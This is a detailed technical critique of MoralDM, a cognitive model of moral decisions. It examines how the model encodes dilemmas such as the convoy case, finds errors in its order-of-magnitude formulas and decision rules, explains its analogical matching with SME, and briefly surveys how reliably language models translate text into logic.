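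A listing in Dehghani's dissertation shows that an encoding can even contain a moral verdict. The listing encodes an Iranian story about Pourya Vali, a champion wrestler who deliberately loses a match so that his poorer opponent can buy a house. One statement assigns high moral value to the option of losing. No sentence in the simplified story evaluates the wrestler's decision, and Dehghani added the symbol `hasHighMoralValue` to the knowledge base. Dehghani labels the listing as EA NLU's output, but either a person or a special rule must have introduced the verdict.

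### What is already settled before the moral reasoning starts?

The encoding of the convoy dilemma gives MoralDM exactly two options, so the program can't evaluate alternatives such as splitting the convoy or asking for more trucks. Human participants sometimes reject a dilemma's assumptions, as did those who refused to treat the two forests as equivalent.

It also determines which option counts as inaction. In the convoy dilemma this follows from the wording, because the trucks are already on the road. If they were still at the depot and you had to send them to one camp or the other, the same numbers of people would live and die, but neither option would be an inaction. MoralDM's rules sometimes select the inaction, so the answer can depend on this label.

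The causal facts are just as important. None of the 44 statements connects the food with either group's deaths. The encoding includes the fact that the order causes 100 people to die, but not how. A participant might instead see diverting the trucks as failing to feed the first camp, or blame the famine for all the deaths, and these views could matter to someone who objects to causing harm directly. The encoding also makes inaction a cause of the 1000 deaths, so the difference between doing harm and allowing it depends heavily on the label "inaction".

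Finally, a person has to enter the protected values. Dehghani's appendix lists ten, each pairing a type of thing with a type of event, such as people with dying, fish with extinction and factory workers with layoffs. Another entry pairs the army with operating in a nature reserve, which is so specific that Dehghani probably wrote it for one of the test dilemmas. A separate list names six kinds of event that count as bad, including dying and deforestation.

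These pairs don't specify who causes the event, whereas Baron and Spranca treat protected values as rules about actions. In the factory dilemma, the stored solution marks both options as involving a protected value, because workers lose their jobs either way. The value alone can't explain the program's choice, so the program must also represent which option is the inaction.

The rules can fail to produce an answer when an entry is missing. This happened to Dehghani and colleagues' program with a dilemma about Israeli settlements, because it could not determine that Israelis might treat the land as a protected value. They reported the failure instead of adding the missing entry.

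The 2015 version uses rules to determine still more before it draws any analogy: whether each choice involves a protected value, how many people it affects, whether it is an act or an omission, and whether the harm is a means or a side effect. The program can therefore use the distinction between means and side effects in its analogies without having to discover it. Blass and Forbus suggest that a later system might learn such facts from examples.

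### Can language models now do the translation?

Language models can read the psychologists' original wording, so the simplified English is no longer necessary. They can also write logic, but it is much less certain that the logic means the same as the text.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, did something close to MoralDM's first step. They had a language model, Gemma-4 31B, extract moral dilemmas from four classic literary works and write each one as a premise and two duties. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then tested whether the duties were each possible alone but impossible together. Of 185 candidates, 156 (84 per cent) passed. The pass rate doesn't measure how accurate the translations were, because a model could invent a consistent conflict that the work doesn't contain. The formulas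 were also simpler than MoralDM's, which have to represent causes and the sizes of groups.

*Incoherent by Design?* (2026) describes a project that translated language models' answers to moral questions into modal logic, the logic of what must or may be true. The researchers used agents running on Google's Gemini but kept human annotators in the process.

Studies of legal text give clearer error rates. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) had five language models translate passages from real confidentiality agreements, and a claim about each passage, into logic. A solver then determined whether the passage implied the claim, contradicted it or did neither. The share of correct final answers ranged from 42 per cent for the small Llama 3.1 8B to 75 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 48 per cent.

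Wang and colleagues say the translation is the main bottleneck, since the solver follows the formulas exactly. Part of the difficulty is deciding which unstated assumptions a translator may add. Their two trained annotators agreed on only 81 per cent of the labels, and most disagreements were about whether a passage supported a claim without further assumptions. The researchers who reworded the factory dilemma faced the same question when they added that the closure causes unemployment.

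A computer can automatically reject malformed translations. *FOL-Proof* (2026) reports that 1288 of 3000 translations by language models on one benchmark, or 43 per cent, were malformed. Errors in well-formed logic are more dangerous because this check does not catch them. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists several types, including invented facts, omitted facts and dropped conditions, as when "every P is Q" becomes "everything is Q". Part of the list comes from an analysis of 604,000 faulty translations by students.

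*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a very small test of four attempts by a language model to turn legal statements into code. Three produced code that ran but had the wrong meaning, including a check that always came out true. The paper recommends testing every translation against concrete cases. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) similarly describes a system that applies legal rules only after they pass test cases written by experts. Its rule engine can guarantee that it applies a rule correctly, but not that the rule matches the law.

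None of these studies tests translation into MoralDM's vocabulary. Newer models may well do better than the ones Wang and colleagues used, and the convoy dilemma is shorter and plainer than a contract. A language model could therefore produce a useful first draft of the dilemma's encoding, but the evidence doesn't justify using that draft without a human check.

Having a language model translate the dilemmas wouldn't necessarily prevent tailoring either. Ritov and Baron published their dilemmas in 1999, so a model may have learned the participants' answers along with the questions. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) also reports that outputs differ between runs even with the settings fixed, so a researcher could keep the run that gives the desired answer. Publishing every run would expose this selection. To prevent the model from drawing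 on known results, researchers would need new dilemmas, translated before anyone has collected participants' answers.

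## How does the model compare outcomes and choose by rule?

MoralDM next classifies the outcomes of the encoded dilemma as close or far apart, which helps determine which choice it makes under its rules. Dehghani and colleagues print formulas for this comparison and apply them to the convoy dilemma, but the formulas don't give the result they report. Applying the formulas in another way does give that result, and the printed code partly supports this interpretation. However, under this interpretation the program ignores how many lives are at stake whenever a protected value is involved.

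### Weighing with a coarse balance

Order-of-magnitude reasoning replaces exact differences with rough judgements, for example that one electric current is negligible compared with another. Olivier Raiman, who designed an early system of this kind, FOG, compared the method to weighing things on a coarse balance. The balance stays level when two loads differ by less than it can detect, so more pairs of loads count as equal on a coarser balance.

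MoralDM's formulas come from ROM(R), a system by the computer scientist Philippe Dague. *Numeric Reasoning with Relative Orders of Magnitude* (Dague, 1993) describes two problems with earlier systems such as FOG. Their relations don't overlap, so a small change in a quantity can move it abruptly from one relation to another. Small approximations can also add up to large errors as the rules are applied. Dague demonstrated this with a heat exchanger, a device that passes heat from one stream of fluid to another. He counted a quantity as negligible if it was at most 10 per cent of another, but after a few steps, purely symbolic rules classed one temperature difference as negligible when it could be half as large as the other.

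ROM(R) avoids such errors by attaching a number, k, to each relation. Two quantities are close at order k if they differ by at most k times the larger one. If 100 is close to 90 at order 0.1, and 90 is close to 81 at order 0.1, ROM(R) derives only that 100 is close to 81 at order 0.19.

An engineer chooses two such numbers to suit the application. Suppose that quantities count as close when they differ by at most 10 per cent of the larger one, and as distant when they differ by at least 30 per cent. Then 80 and 100 are neither close nor distant. They are "comparable", another of Dague's relations, which here allows differences of up to 70 per cent. The numbers 50 and 100 are both comparable and distant. This overlap lets ROM(R) represent a gradual change from one order of magnitude to the next.

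### MoralDM's three relations

Dehghani and colleagues thought that one number and three relations were more plausible for moral decisions. For quantities A and B, and a value of k between 0 and 1:

- A and B are close if |A − B| ≤ k · max(|A|, |B|).
- A is smaller than B if |A| ≤ k · |B|.
- A and B are distant if |A − B| > k · max(|A|, |B|).

The vertical bars mean the size of a number without its sign, and "max" picks the larger of two sizes. For example, 100 and 1000 differ by 900. They are distant at k = 0.5, where the limit is 500, but close at k = 0.95, where the limit is 950. A larger k therefore makes the comparison coarser.

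With a single k, every pair is either close or distant, but not both. The MoralDM team chose Dague's system partly because its overlapping relations allow smooth transitions, but their simplification makes the change from distant to close abrupt. Dague (1988) had already noted in *Order of Magnitude Reasoning Revisited* that merging the two scales into one makes it impossible to express smooth changes. The "smaller" relation overlaps with the other two, but none of the printed decision rules uses it.

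### Turning outcomes into utilities

Before comparing the options, the module gives each one a utility by counting the people or things it affects. The count is positive if the option prevents something bad or brings about something good, and negative if it brings about something bad or prevents something good. Diverting the convoy saves 1000 people and kills 100, so its utility is 1000 − 100 = +900.

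Leaving the convoy alone has a utility of −900, calculated "using the same procedure". Presumably the 1000 deaths count as −1000, and the 100 people who stay alive in the first camp count as +100. The *MoralDM* paper treats the traffic dilemma in the same way. Moving the money saves 200 lives but causes 50 deaths, so Dehghani and colleagues assign +150 to moving it and −150 to leaving it where it is.

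This method counts every life twice, once under each option, so the two convoy totals differ by 1800 although diverting the trucks leaves only 900 more people alive. Double counting doesn't affect which option has the higher utility, but it gives the two utilities opposite signs, and the test for closeness doesn't work when the signs differ. Counting only deaths would have given −100 and −1000, which have the same sign.

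### How the program sets k

The starting value of k depends on the two quantities being compared, *a* and *b*:

k = 1 − |a/b|

The reason for this formula is easiest to see with two positive numbers, where *a* is the smaller. For 100 and 1000, k is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. Their difference of 900 is 0.9 times the larger number, so the pair is on the border between close and distant. Any increase in k makes the pair close, and any decrease makes it distant.

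The program moves k by a step called ε (epsilon):

- ε = k/(1 − k) if k is below ½
- ε = (1 − k)/k if k is ½ or more

The program uses k + ε if the dilemma involves a protected value and k − ε otherwise. For 100 and 1000, ε is 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11, so k rises to about 1.01 with a protected value and falls to about 0.79 without one.

The value 1.01 is already outside the stated range of 0 to 1. Dehghani calls ε infinitesimal, but it can be as large as 1. This happens at k = ½, where the two adjusted values are 1.5 and −0.5. The formula may be adapted from Dague's. In ROM(R), a parameter also called ε corresponds to the ratio between the two chosen numbers, which is k/(1 − k) if the numbers are k and 1 − k.

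### Checking the convoy calculation

In the published example, *a* is 900 and *b* is −900, so |a/b| = 1 and k = 0. Dehghani and colleagues then give ε as 1. The protected value of human life raises k from 0 to 1, and they report that the utilities are now close. They write that without a protected value, k would have stayed at 0 and the utilities would have been distant. The same figures appear in *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* and in the dissertation.

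This calculation has two mistakes. The first is the value of ε. Since k is below ½, the formula gives ε = 0/(1 − 0) = 0. The other formula would divide by zero, so neither gives 1. With ε = 0, the protected value has no effect on k.

The second mistake remains even if ε is 1. The difference between +900 and −900 is 1800. At k = 1, the limit for closeness is 1 × 900 = 900, so the two utilities are still distant. With a protected value and distant outcomes, the program's rules select the option with the higher utility. Here that option is diverting the convoy, which is the opposite of the published answer.

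No value of k in the allowed range would help, because the difference between a positive and a negative number is always greater than the size of either one. Dague's system gives the same result. *Consistent Relative and Absolute Order-of-Magnitude Models* (Travé-Massuyès, Prats and colleagues, 2002) restates his definition as a condition on the ratio of the two quantities. For k below 1, two non-zero quantities are close if their ratio lies between 1 − k and 1/(1 − k). Both limits are positive, so +900 and −900, whose ratio is −1, are not close. In Dague's formal system, even comparable quantities must have the same sign.

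Ignoring the signs doesn't make the example work either. Both totals would then be 900, so they would be close at any k, with or without a protected value. In the published example, they have to be close in one case and distant in the other.

The table compares the published result with what the formulas give. In the last row, the quantities are the 100 people who die and the 1000 who are saved if the convoy changes course.

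| Calculation | k with a protected value | Relation with a protected value | Relation without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published result | 1 | close | distant |
| Printed formulas, +900 and −900 | 0 | distant | distant |
| The same totals, with ε set to 1 | 1 | distant | distant |
| 900 and 900, signs ignored | 0 | close | close |
| 100 and 1000, signs ignored | 1.01 | close | distant |

Only the last row matches the published relations. It also fits Dehghani and colleagues' reason for the starting value of k, which is that this value places the pair between close and distant.

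### What the printed code does

Appendix B of the dissertation suggests that the program did use the numbers in the last row. The rule for an option that both harms and saves people counts those harmed, multiplies that number by −1, and then counts those saved. It passes the two results to `findInitialK`, the function that sets the starting k. For the convoy, they would be −100 and 1000, not +900 and −900. The formula for k ignores signs, so k would be 0.9.

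The same rule then passes −100 and 1000 to `utilRelation`, which determines how they are related. If that function keeps the minus sign, the difference is 1100, which is above the limit of about 1011, so the pair is still distant. If it ignores the sign, the difference is 900 and the pair is close. Dehghani doesn't print the definitions of `utilRelation`, `findInitialK` or the function that computes ε. Appendix C describes the solved convoy dilemma but refers readers to online files for the reasoning trace.

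The printed rule also differs from the main text. It compares the good and bad consequences of a single option, whereas the module described in the text compares the two options' totals. Another function, `compareUtils`, apparently compares the options afterwards, but its definition isn't printed either.

The running program may therefore have been free of these mistakes. It reportedly left the convoy alone, whereas a program that followed the printed example literally would have diverted it. Still, nobody could rebuild the module from the published description and get the published answer without changing something. The description also isn't evidence that order-of-magnitude reasoning explains the human judgement, because it doesn't lead to that judgement.

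### Does the number of lives matter?

If the program does code one option as +X and the other as −X, then |a/b| is 1 and k is 0, whatever X is. A convoy that saves 101 people and kills 100 has totals of +1 and −1, while a convoy that saves a million people and kills one has totals of +999,999 and −999,999. The program starts with the same k for both dilemmas and adjusts it in the same way, so it must class their outcomes alike despite the difference in the number of lives.

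The more charitable reading has the same problem for a different reason. If the program compares the sizes of the two groups, the starting k always puts them exactly on the border of "close", because the formula calculates k from those two groups. A protected value then moves the pair into "close", so the program would choose inaction whether 100 deaths would save 1000 people or one death would save a million.

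On this reading, the program is stricter than the people it models, since participants who called a value absolute still responded to the amount and probability of harm. One of the program's rules also becomes pointless, because it covers dilemmas in which a protected value is at stake but the outcomes are far apart, and such dilemmas can't arise. The rule suggests that the designers wanted a large enough benefit to override the value.

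A fixed k would avoid the problem. If k were always 0.95 when a protected value was involved, the program would not divert the convoy if 100 people would die, since the difference of 900 is below the limit of 950. It would divert the convoy if 20 people would die, since the difference of 980 is above the limit. The program would refuse to act whenever deaths were at least 5 per cent of the lives saved. Researchers could then estimate k from the largest harm that participants say they would accept. In Dague's method, the user likewise chooses the numbers for a whole field of application instead of recalculating them for each pair of quantities.

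### Adjusting for the kind of intervention

The program also changes k according to how the harm comes about. Waldmann and Dieterich found that people accept acting on the threat more readily than acting on a victim. To match this, the program should be more sensitive to differences between outcomes when the action is on the threat (a lower k) than when it is on a victim (a higher k). Dehghani and colleagues also cite a suggestion that people become less sensitive to numbers when they cause harm directly, which would mean a lower k for indirect harm.

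The four accounts of the program don't agree on these adjustments:

| Account | Acting on the threat | Acting on a victim | Indirect harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Order of Magnitude Reasoning* | less sensitive | more sensitive | less sensitive |
| *MoralDM* | less sensitive | more sensitive | less sensitive |
| *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* | less sensitive | more sensitive | more sensitive |
| Dehghani's dissertation | more sensitive | less sensitive | less sensitive |
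| Direction suggested by the experiments | more sensitive | less sensitive | more sensitive |

All three papers from 2008 have the first two adjustments the wrong way round. Two of them also misreport Waldmann and Dieterich's finding, so the adjustment matches the finding as they report it. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* reports the finding correctly but describes a program that does the opposite, and calls this "consistent with psychological findings".

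Dehghani corrected the first two adjustments in the dissertation, although its background chapter still contains the reversed finding. The dissertation is also inconsistent about indirect harm, which makes the program less sensitive in the main text but can make it more sensitive in the code printed in Appendix B. There, the rule `doubleEffect` increases sensitivity when a direct consequence leads to a further one that involves a protected value, which is a form of indirect harm.

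The convoy example avoids these conflicts because both options are treated as having the same causal structure, and k depends only on the protected value. The adjustments matter more in the restaurant bomb example, where either one person or nine people die. Comparing those two numbers gives a starting k of 8/9, or about 0.89, and ε is 0.125. The protected value of human life adds one step.

If someone throws the bomb onto the patio, the dissertation's procedure then subtracts a step for acting on the threat. This brings k back to exactly 8/9, the border value, and the outcomes count as close because the formula uses ≤. If someone throws a person onto the bomb, the procedure adds a second step, and the outcomes are again close. So, leaving aside any adjustment for indirect harm, the program would choose inaction in both versions, while participants tended to recommend throwing the bomb.

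The program would separate the two versions correctly if it treated the border as distant. With the adjustments in the 2008 papers, the same change would make the program throw the person but not the bomb, the reverse of the human pattern. So an important prediction depends on how the code handles an exact tie, which none of the accounts discusses.

### The three decision rules

The first-principles module receives the relation between the outcomes and applies one of three rules. *MoralDM* groups these rules into two modes, but the choices are the same.

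| Rule in the code | Protected value | Outcomes | Option selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| `utilitarianChoice` | none | any relation | the one with the highest utility |
| `pureDeontologicalChoice` | yes | not distant | inaction |
| `utilDeontologicalChoice` | yes | distant | the one with the highest utility |

When there is no protected value, the program picks the highest utility whatever the relation is, so k has no influence on the rules. It matters only when a protected value is at stake, where it decides between inaction and the highest utility. Only the second rule can select an option with a lower utility, so the first-principles module's whole account of why people depart from counting lives depends on that rule. (For Iranian participants, Dehghani later added a rule that can approve a sacrifice.)

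The papers describe the second rule as selecting the option that doesn't violate a protected value, but the printed rule works differently. It returns an option if three conditions hold:

1. The option itself involves a protected value.
2. The outcomes of the decision are not distant.
3. The option is an inaction.

These conditions do not check whether inaction avoids a violation. The first condition requires inaction to involve the protected value too, and in the convoy dilemma the deaths of the 1000 people meet it. The refusal to divert the convoy therefore comes from a built-in preference for inaction, which the protected value only triggers.

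This preference is a reasonable way to represent omission bias, but the program doesn't derive it from anything more basic. It reproduces the majority's answer to the convoy dilemma because its designers wrote that kind of answer into the rule. The program's agreement with people on dilemmas of the same form is therefore weak evidence about how people reach their judgements.

The conditions as printed also fail to cover one case. Suppose that acting would violate a protected value, inaction would not, and acting has the higher utility. If the outcomes are not distant, none of the three rules applies. The first rule is ruled out because the option with the highest utility involves a protected value, and the second because inaction does not involve one. Yet this is the clearest case for refusing on principle to act. The module would return nothing, and the analogical module would have to make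 the choice.

The knowledge base lists the thing first and the event second, as in "person, dying", but two of the five printed rules for detecting protected values use the opposite order, so they couldn't match those entries. One of the two is meant to detect harm that an action causes, such as the 100 deaths from diverting the convoy. This problem is smaller and may only be an error in the listing, but it also makes the program harder to rebuild from the dissertation.

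### One kind of good at a time

Dehghani acknowledges that MoralDM can handle trade-offs only within a single kind of moral good, such as lives against lives. Many real dilemmas involve trade-offs between different kinds, such as his example of land against human life. He thinks people settle these conflicts largely through emotion, including the feelings they expect to have after giving something up, so he proposes adding an emotion module.

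The program's method of calculating utility would cause problems even if emotion played no part. Each affected person or thing adds or subtracts one, whether the event is a death, a job loss or the extinction of a species. This works when both options involve the same kind of loss, because the unit is the same for both, but the totals mean very little when the kinds of loss differ.

If diverting the convoy would kill 100 people and save 1000 cattle, counting each person and animal as one would give the diversion a utility of +900, just as before. The list of protected values includes human deaths but not cattle deaths, so only the diversion involves a protected value. If the program classed the outcomes as close, the printed rules would give no answer. If it classed them as distant, the rules would select the diversion, killing 100 people to save the cattle.

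## How does the model choose by analogy with earlier cases?

If the rules return no answer, MoralDM's choice depends entirely on the solved cases that SME matches with the new dilemma.

### How SME matches two descriptions

Gentner's structure-mapping theory separates attributes, which describe one thing, from relations, which connect several. Being a refugee camp is an attribute, while transporting food to a camp is a relation. Higher-order relations connect whole statements, as when choosing an option leads to a rescue. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017), in *Extending SME to Handle Large-Scale Cognitive Modeling*, set out the constraints that the theory places on a match:

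- Each item in one case corresponds to at most one item in the other.
- If two statements correspond, the things they are about must correspond too, in the same roles.
- Relations normally have to be identical, so "causes" can match "causes" but not "precedes".
- A connected system of matches, especially one that higher-order relations hold together, is better than a collection of isolated matches.

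Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, in *The Structure-Mapping Engine*, present SME as a program for exploring this theory. It needs no advance information about the point of a comparison. According to *The SME algorithm, version 4*, a supplement to the 2017 article, the program works like this:

1. It pairs every statement in the old case with every statement in the new case that uses the same relation, and then pairs the things those statements are about. Many of these pairs contradict each other.
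2. It removes any pair of statements whose parts can't correspond, and records which pairs would break the one-to-one rule if it kept both.
3. It gives each pair a score that depends on the larger matching statements to which the pair belongs.
4. It groups each top-level pair with everything beneath it. These groups are called kernels.
5. It takes the kernel with the highest score and adds the others in descending order, skipping any that conflict with what it already has. The result is a mapping. SME can produce up to three mappings, but keeps an alternative only if it scores at least 80 per cent as high as the best.
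6. It looks for statements in the old case that connect to the mapping but have no counterpart in the new case. It rewrites them in the new case's terms, and these are the candidate inferences.

Step 5 may miss the best mapping, because SME doesn't try every combination of kernels. Forbus and his co-authors accept this because an exhaustive search quickly becomes impractical as descriptions grow.

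The scoring in step 3 produces the preference for connected relations. By default, a pair of objects, or of statements with the same relation, starts at 0.0005. SME then adds eight times the combined score of the pairs directly above it. Suppose that in both cases, choosing to act leads to a rescue. The pair of "leads to" statements has nothing above it, so it stays at 0.0005. The pair of choices inside it gets 0.0005 + 8 × 0.0005 = 0.0045, and the pair of actions inside those choices gets 0.0005 + 8 × 0.0045 = 0.0365. Without the "leads to" statements, the actions would get 0.0045, so sharing this one higher-order relation makes their score about eight times as high.

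Experiments on ordinary comparisons support parts of this account. Forbus and colleagues describe a study of metaphors such as "Some suburbs are parasites". People with enough time strongly prefer this to "Some parasites are suburbs". When participants had to answer within 600 milliseconds, they found both versions equally easy to understand, but by 1200 milliseconds the preferred version had an advantage. This fits a process that first aligns two descriptions without favouring either direction and only later draws inferences from one to the other.

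The moral dilemmas in Forbus and colleagues' sample contained 31 relations on average, whereas estimates of short-term memory capacity are around four chunks. They reply that people can hold much more when they read meaningful, well-connected text. All this makes SME a reasonable component for a cognitive model, but it isn't evidence that people settle moral dilemmas by consulting precedents.

### From the factories to the convoy

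Dehghani illustrates the module with the factory dilemma, in which an office could move its funding from a plant with 50 workers to one with 500. MoralDM has already solved this case by leaving the funding where it is, and now has to decide about the convoy.

The dissertation prints the encodings of both dilemmas. Applying SME's constraints to them gives these correspondences:

| Factory dilemma (solved) | Convoy dilemma (new) | What connects them |
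|---|---|---|
| The event of choosing | The event of choosing | Each has two options |
| Transferring the money | Ordering the convoy to the second camp | Each is an option, "you" perform it, and it is the means of a rescue |
| Not transferring the money | Not giving the order | Each is an option and the omission of the other option |
| Rescuing the 500 workers | Rescuing the 1000 people | Each follows from choosing to act |
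| The 500 workers | The 1000 people | Each group benefits from the rescue |
| The 50 workers | The 100 people | Each is a group with a stated size, and the larger groups already correspond |
| The first plant | The first camp | Each is where the support or food is going |

SME has to reject some plausible matches to reach this mapping. In the factory case, choosing to transfer the money leads to a rescue. In the convoy case, choosing the order leads to a rescue, and choosing inaction leads to 1000 deaths. SME initially pairs the factory statement with both convoy statements because all three use the same "leads to" relation. If it kept the wrong pair, transferring the money would correspond to leaving the convoy alone, and the precedent would support diverting the trucks. The one-to-one rule prevents SME from keeping both pairs. It should keep the correct one because other statements also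 connect the transfer with the order, including those about who acts and how the rescue happens.

The encodings also fail to capture that doing nothing leads to the larger loss in both dilemmas, a similarity that a human reader would probably notice at once. EA NLU represents death as an event and unemployment as a state, so it uses two different "leads to" relations. SME doesn't match these by default, although it has an option for matching relations in a close common category. The correspondences in the table don't depend on that option. They come mainly from the structure of the choice and the rescue, and much less from the harm.

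The decision comes from two statements that MoralDM added when it solved the factory case. One records the decision, `(makeDecision inaction)`. The other gives the reason: both options involve a protected value, the outcomes are not far apart, and the chosen option is an inaction.

The convoy case has no `makeDecision` statement yet, so SME copies the one from the factory case and replaces "not transferring the money" with its counterpart, "not giving the order". The resulting candidate inference is that MoralDM should choose not to give the order. By default, SME can carry over a statement even if only a shared object connects it to the mapping. A stricter setting that requires a shared statement would block this inference, because `makeDecision` contains only the inaction.

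### Which precedents count?

The module accepts a precedent's decision only if the precedent passes several tests.

The similarity score must be above a threshold, which the dissertation sets at 0.45 after a trial on four of the test dilemmas. The factory and convoy dilemmas score 0.474, so this precedent only just passes. The score is SME's total for the mapping, normalised by the size of the scenario because long descriptions would otherwise tend to score higher than short ones. Neither the 2008 papers nor the dissertation gives the formula or specifies which scenario's size is used. Details with no counterpart in the other case presumably lower the normalised score. If so, leaving the aeroplanes out of the simplified convoy dilemma could have helped the precedent pass.

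The two dilemmas must also have the same order-of-magnitude relation between their outcomes because, according to Dehghani and colleagues, a different relation probably calls for a different kind of reasoning. This test may exclude very little, since the program's formulas put dilemmas with protected values and the same causal structure in the same class, whatever their numbers. The program could therefore use a precedent with a tiny net gain to settle a dilemma with an enormous one.

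In 2009, Dehghani added a test of intention. If the choice in the precedent expressed a morally valuable intention, the corresponding choice in the new dilemma must express one too. Without this test, the program might apply the lesson of a story about a generous sacrifice to somebody with a selfish motive. The factory and convoy dilemmas pass the test because their intentions don't differ in this respect.

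The printed rules for this test recognise risking or sacrificing one's own life and helping a young person to gain an honour, but they reject any choice that hurts a Muslim. Dehghani says the test is especially important for an experiment with Iranian stories. The test should probably count as part of the model of Iranian culture, since it isn't a general method for comparing intentions.

After these tests, each accepted precedent has one vote, and the option with the most votes wins. In a tie, the module chooses the option whose precedents have the higher average similarity. Similarity does not otherwise affect the vote, so if one precedent with a score of 0.80 supports acting and two with scores of 0.46 and 0.47 support inaction, the module chooses inaction.

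### When rules and precedents disagree

The 2008 version of MoralDM uses analogy mainly as a backup. It has no separate retrieval step, and it follows the rules whenever they disagree with analogy. Forbus and colleagues write that MoralDM "relies heavily on analogical retrieval", which overstates the role of analogy in that version.

Giving the rules priority helped in at least one test. Dehghani and colleagues report in *MoralDM* that analogy gave the wrong answer in one of Waldmann and Dieterich's four dilemmas, while the rules gave the right one. They attribute the mistake to that dilemma's different causal structure.

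Dehghani gives the torpedo dilemma as an example of the same problem. Acting on the torpedo itself saves the six soldiers it threatens, but nothing in the convoy dilemma corresponds to the torpedo. Dehghani says such differences produce invalid mappings and therefore incorrect decisions.

The 2009 procedure lets a very similar precedent override the rules, but Dehghani doesn't state in the dissertation how similar it must be. It is also unclear what happens when the other precedents outvote the nearest one. Dehghani's wording suggests that the program still follows the nearest precedent, in which case a disagreement with the rules could make the program go against most of its precedents.

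This change strengthens the claim that MoralDM reasons by analogy. A precedent can now alter an answer the rules have already given, which fits Weber's recognition-based mode of decision. The program could, for example, learn an exception to one of its own rules.

However, the change can matter only when a precedent is very similar to the new dilemma but has a different verdict from the one the rules would give. That should be rare if the rules also decided the precedent, because nearly identical descriptions will usually satisfy the same conditions. The precedent must also have the same order-of-magnitude relation as the new dilemma, which removes one of the more likely reasons for the rules to give different verdicts.

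The 2009 procedure therefore matters mainly when verdicts enter the case library from elsewhere, such as from a traditional story in which the hero has already chosen. In the dissertation's two tests of the whole program on the psychologists' dilemmas, the rules were right whenever they and the precedent gave different answers.

### What does analogy add?

In these tests, the first precedent had to come from the rules. The factory case is stored with the rules' verdict and reasons, so when the program uses it to decide about the convoy, it also applies the rules' preference for inaction.

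The 2008 papers by Dehghani and colleagues show how circular this can become. *An Integrated Reasoning Approach* uses the traffic dilemma to solve the convoy dilemma, and *MoralDM* does the reverse. Either order works, but the rules can supply the verdict for whichever dilemma comes first. If both modules then choose inaction, their agreement is not independent evidence for that answer.

Analogy lets the program decide some dilemmas that its rules can't, because it can work even when the program lacks some of the relevant knowledge. The rule for inaction applies only if the program can establish each of its conditions, including that a protected value is at stake. With an analogy, the program doesn't have to prove those conditions again. It reuses the old verdict if the new dilemma is similar enough overall and passes the other tests. As a result, it can also reuse a verdict in a case where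 the original reason no longer applies.

### The settlement dilemma

The program's answer to Ritov and Baron's dilemma about Israeli settlements depended on this tolerance. The rules couldn't identify the land as a protected value and gave no answer, but the analogical module gave the same answer as the participants. Dehghani and colleagues say that the module solved such cases through their similarity to others, such as a dilemma in which saving a nature reserve was a protected value.

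The knowledge base in Dehghani's dissertation has an entry for the army operating in a nature reserve, but none for land. It seems that someone entered a value for the reserve, the rules used it to reach a verdict, and analogy extended that verdict to the settlements. If so, the program applied one piece of moral knowledge to a situation nobody had prepared it for. Adding an entry for land would also have solved this dilemma, but someone would first have had to notice that it was missing.

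This success is hard to reconcile with the published procedure. A program that finds no protected value should choose the option with the highest utility, yet the rules reportedly returned nothing. Without a protected value, the program should also have compared outcomes more finely, as in the published convoy example, where the outcomes would then have been far apart. The outcomes in the nature reserve dilemma were presumably close, since the rules choose inaction only when outcomes are not far apart. The module should then have rejected the reserve as a precedent, because the relation between outcomes differed in the two dilemmas.

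The program may have used the precedent to infer the missing protected value before comparing the outcomes. Dehghani and colleagues say at one point that the analogical module helps to determine whether a new case involves such values. A candidate inference could supply that fact, because solved cases record which options involve a protected value. But in their step-by-step account, the program compares the outcomes before it looks for analogies, and they don't mention repeating the comparison. The program may instead have failed to calculate the outcomes at all. That would explain why the rules returned nothing, but not how the precedent passed the test.

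The settlement dilemma was also among those the researchers encoded by hand, so its similarity to the reserve depends partly on which relations they chose to include. They may have chosen them without thinking of the reserve, but they lacked the usual protection against tailoring the description to match it.

Finally, the precedents in this test probably all supported the same answer. Dehghani and colleagues report that participants rejected the option with the higher utility in all twelve of Ritov and Baron's dilemmas, which for dilemmas of this form means choosing inaction. If every stored verdict was inaction, any accepted precedent, whether the traffic dilemma or the nature reserve, would have given the right answer as long as SME matched the options correctly.

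The module failed on another of the twelve dilemmas, one whose causal structure was very different from the rest, so it didn't accept every precedent it had. But to test whether it can recognise which precedent is morally relevant, researchers would also need to add similar cases to the library in which most people choose to act. The program would then have to follow the reserve case and ignore the added ones.

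## How often do the model's choices match people's?

MoralDM made the same choice as the participants in 15 of the 16 dilemmas its builders tested it on in 2008. Two papers describe the tests, and the dissertation repeats the tests from one of them. The table shows how often the whole program and each module by itself matched the participants' choices.

| Test | Dilemmas | Whole program | Rules | Analogy |
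|---|---|---|---|---|
| *An Integrated Reasoning Approach*, eight dilemmas | 4 from Waldmann and Dieterich, 4 from Ritov and Baron | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| *An Integrated Reasoning Approach*, twelve dilemmas | 12 from Ritov and Baron | 11 | 8 | 11 |
| *MoralDM*, four dilemmas | 4 from Waldmann and Dieterich | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| *MoralDM*, twelve dilemmas | 12 from Ritov and Baron | 11 | 8 | 11 |

The whole program's 34 successes in 36 attempts involve only 16 different dilemmas. Four of the dilemmas in the eight-dilemma test come from Ritov and Baron. Dehghani names them as the convoy, the dam, the forest and the factory, and all four are also among the twelve. The other four are the Waldmann and Dieterich dilemmas that *MoralDM* tests separately.

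In the eight-dilemma test, the rules solved the four dilemmas that both tests share (convoy, dam, forest and factory). In the larger test, they solved only 8 of 12. If the rules didn't change between the tests, all four failures, including the three dilemmas that analogy solved after the rules returned nothing, were among the eight that the researchers encoded by hand.

### Where the precedents came from

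The program started the eight-dilemma test with an empty case library and stored each correct decision as it went. Analogy failed on the first dilemma because there was nothing to compare it with, and on two others because their causal structure was too different. Dehghani and colleagues don't report the order of the dilemmas, although a different order could have changed analogy's score.

For each dilemma in *MoralDM*, the researchers instead gave the program all the others in the set, already solved. It had three precedents for each Waldmann and Dieterich dilemma and eleven for each Ritov and Baron dilemma.

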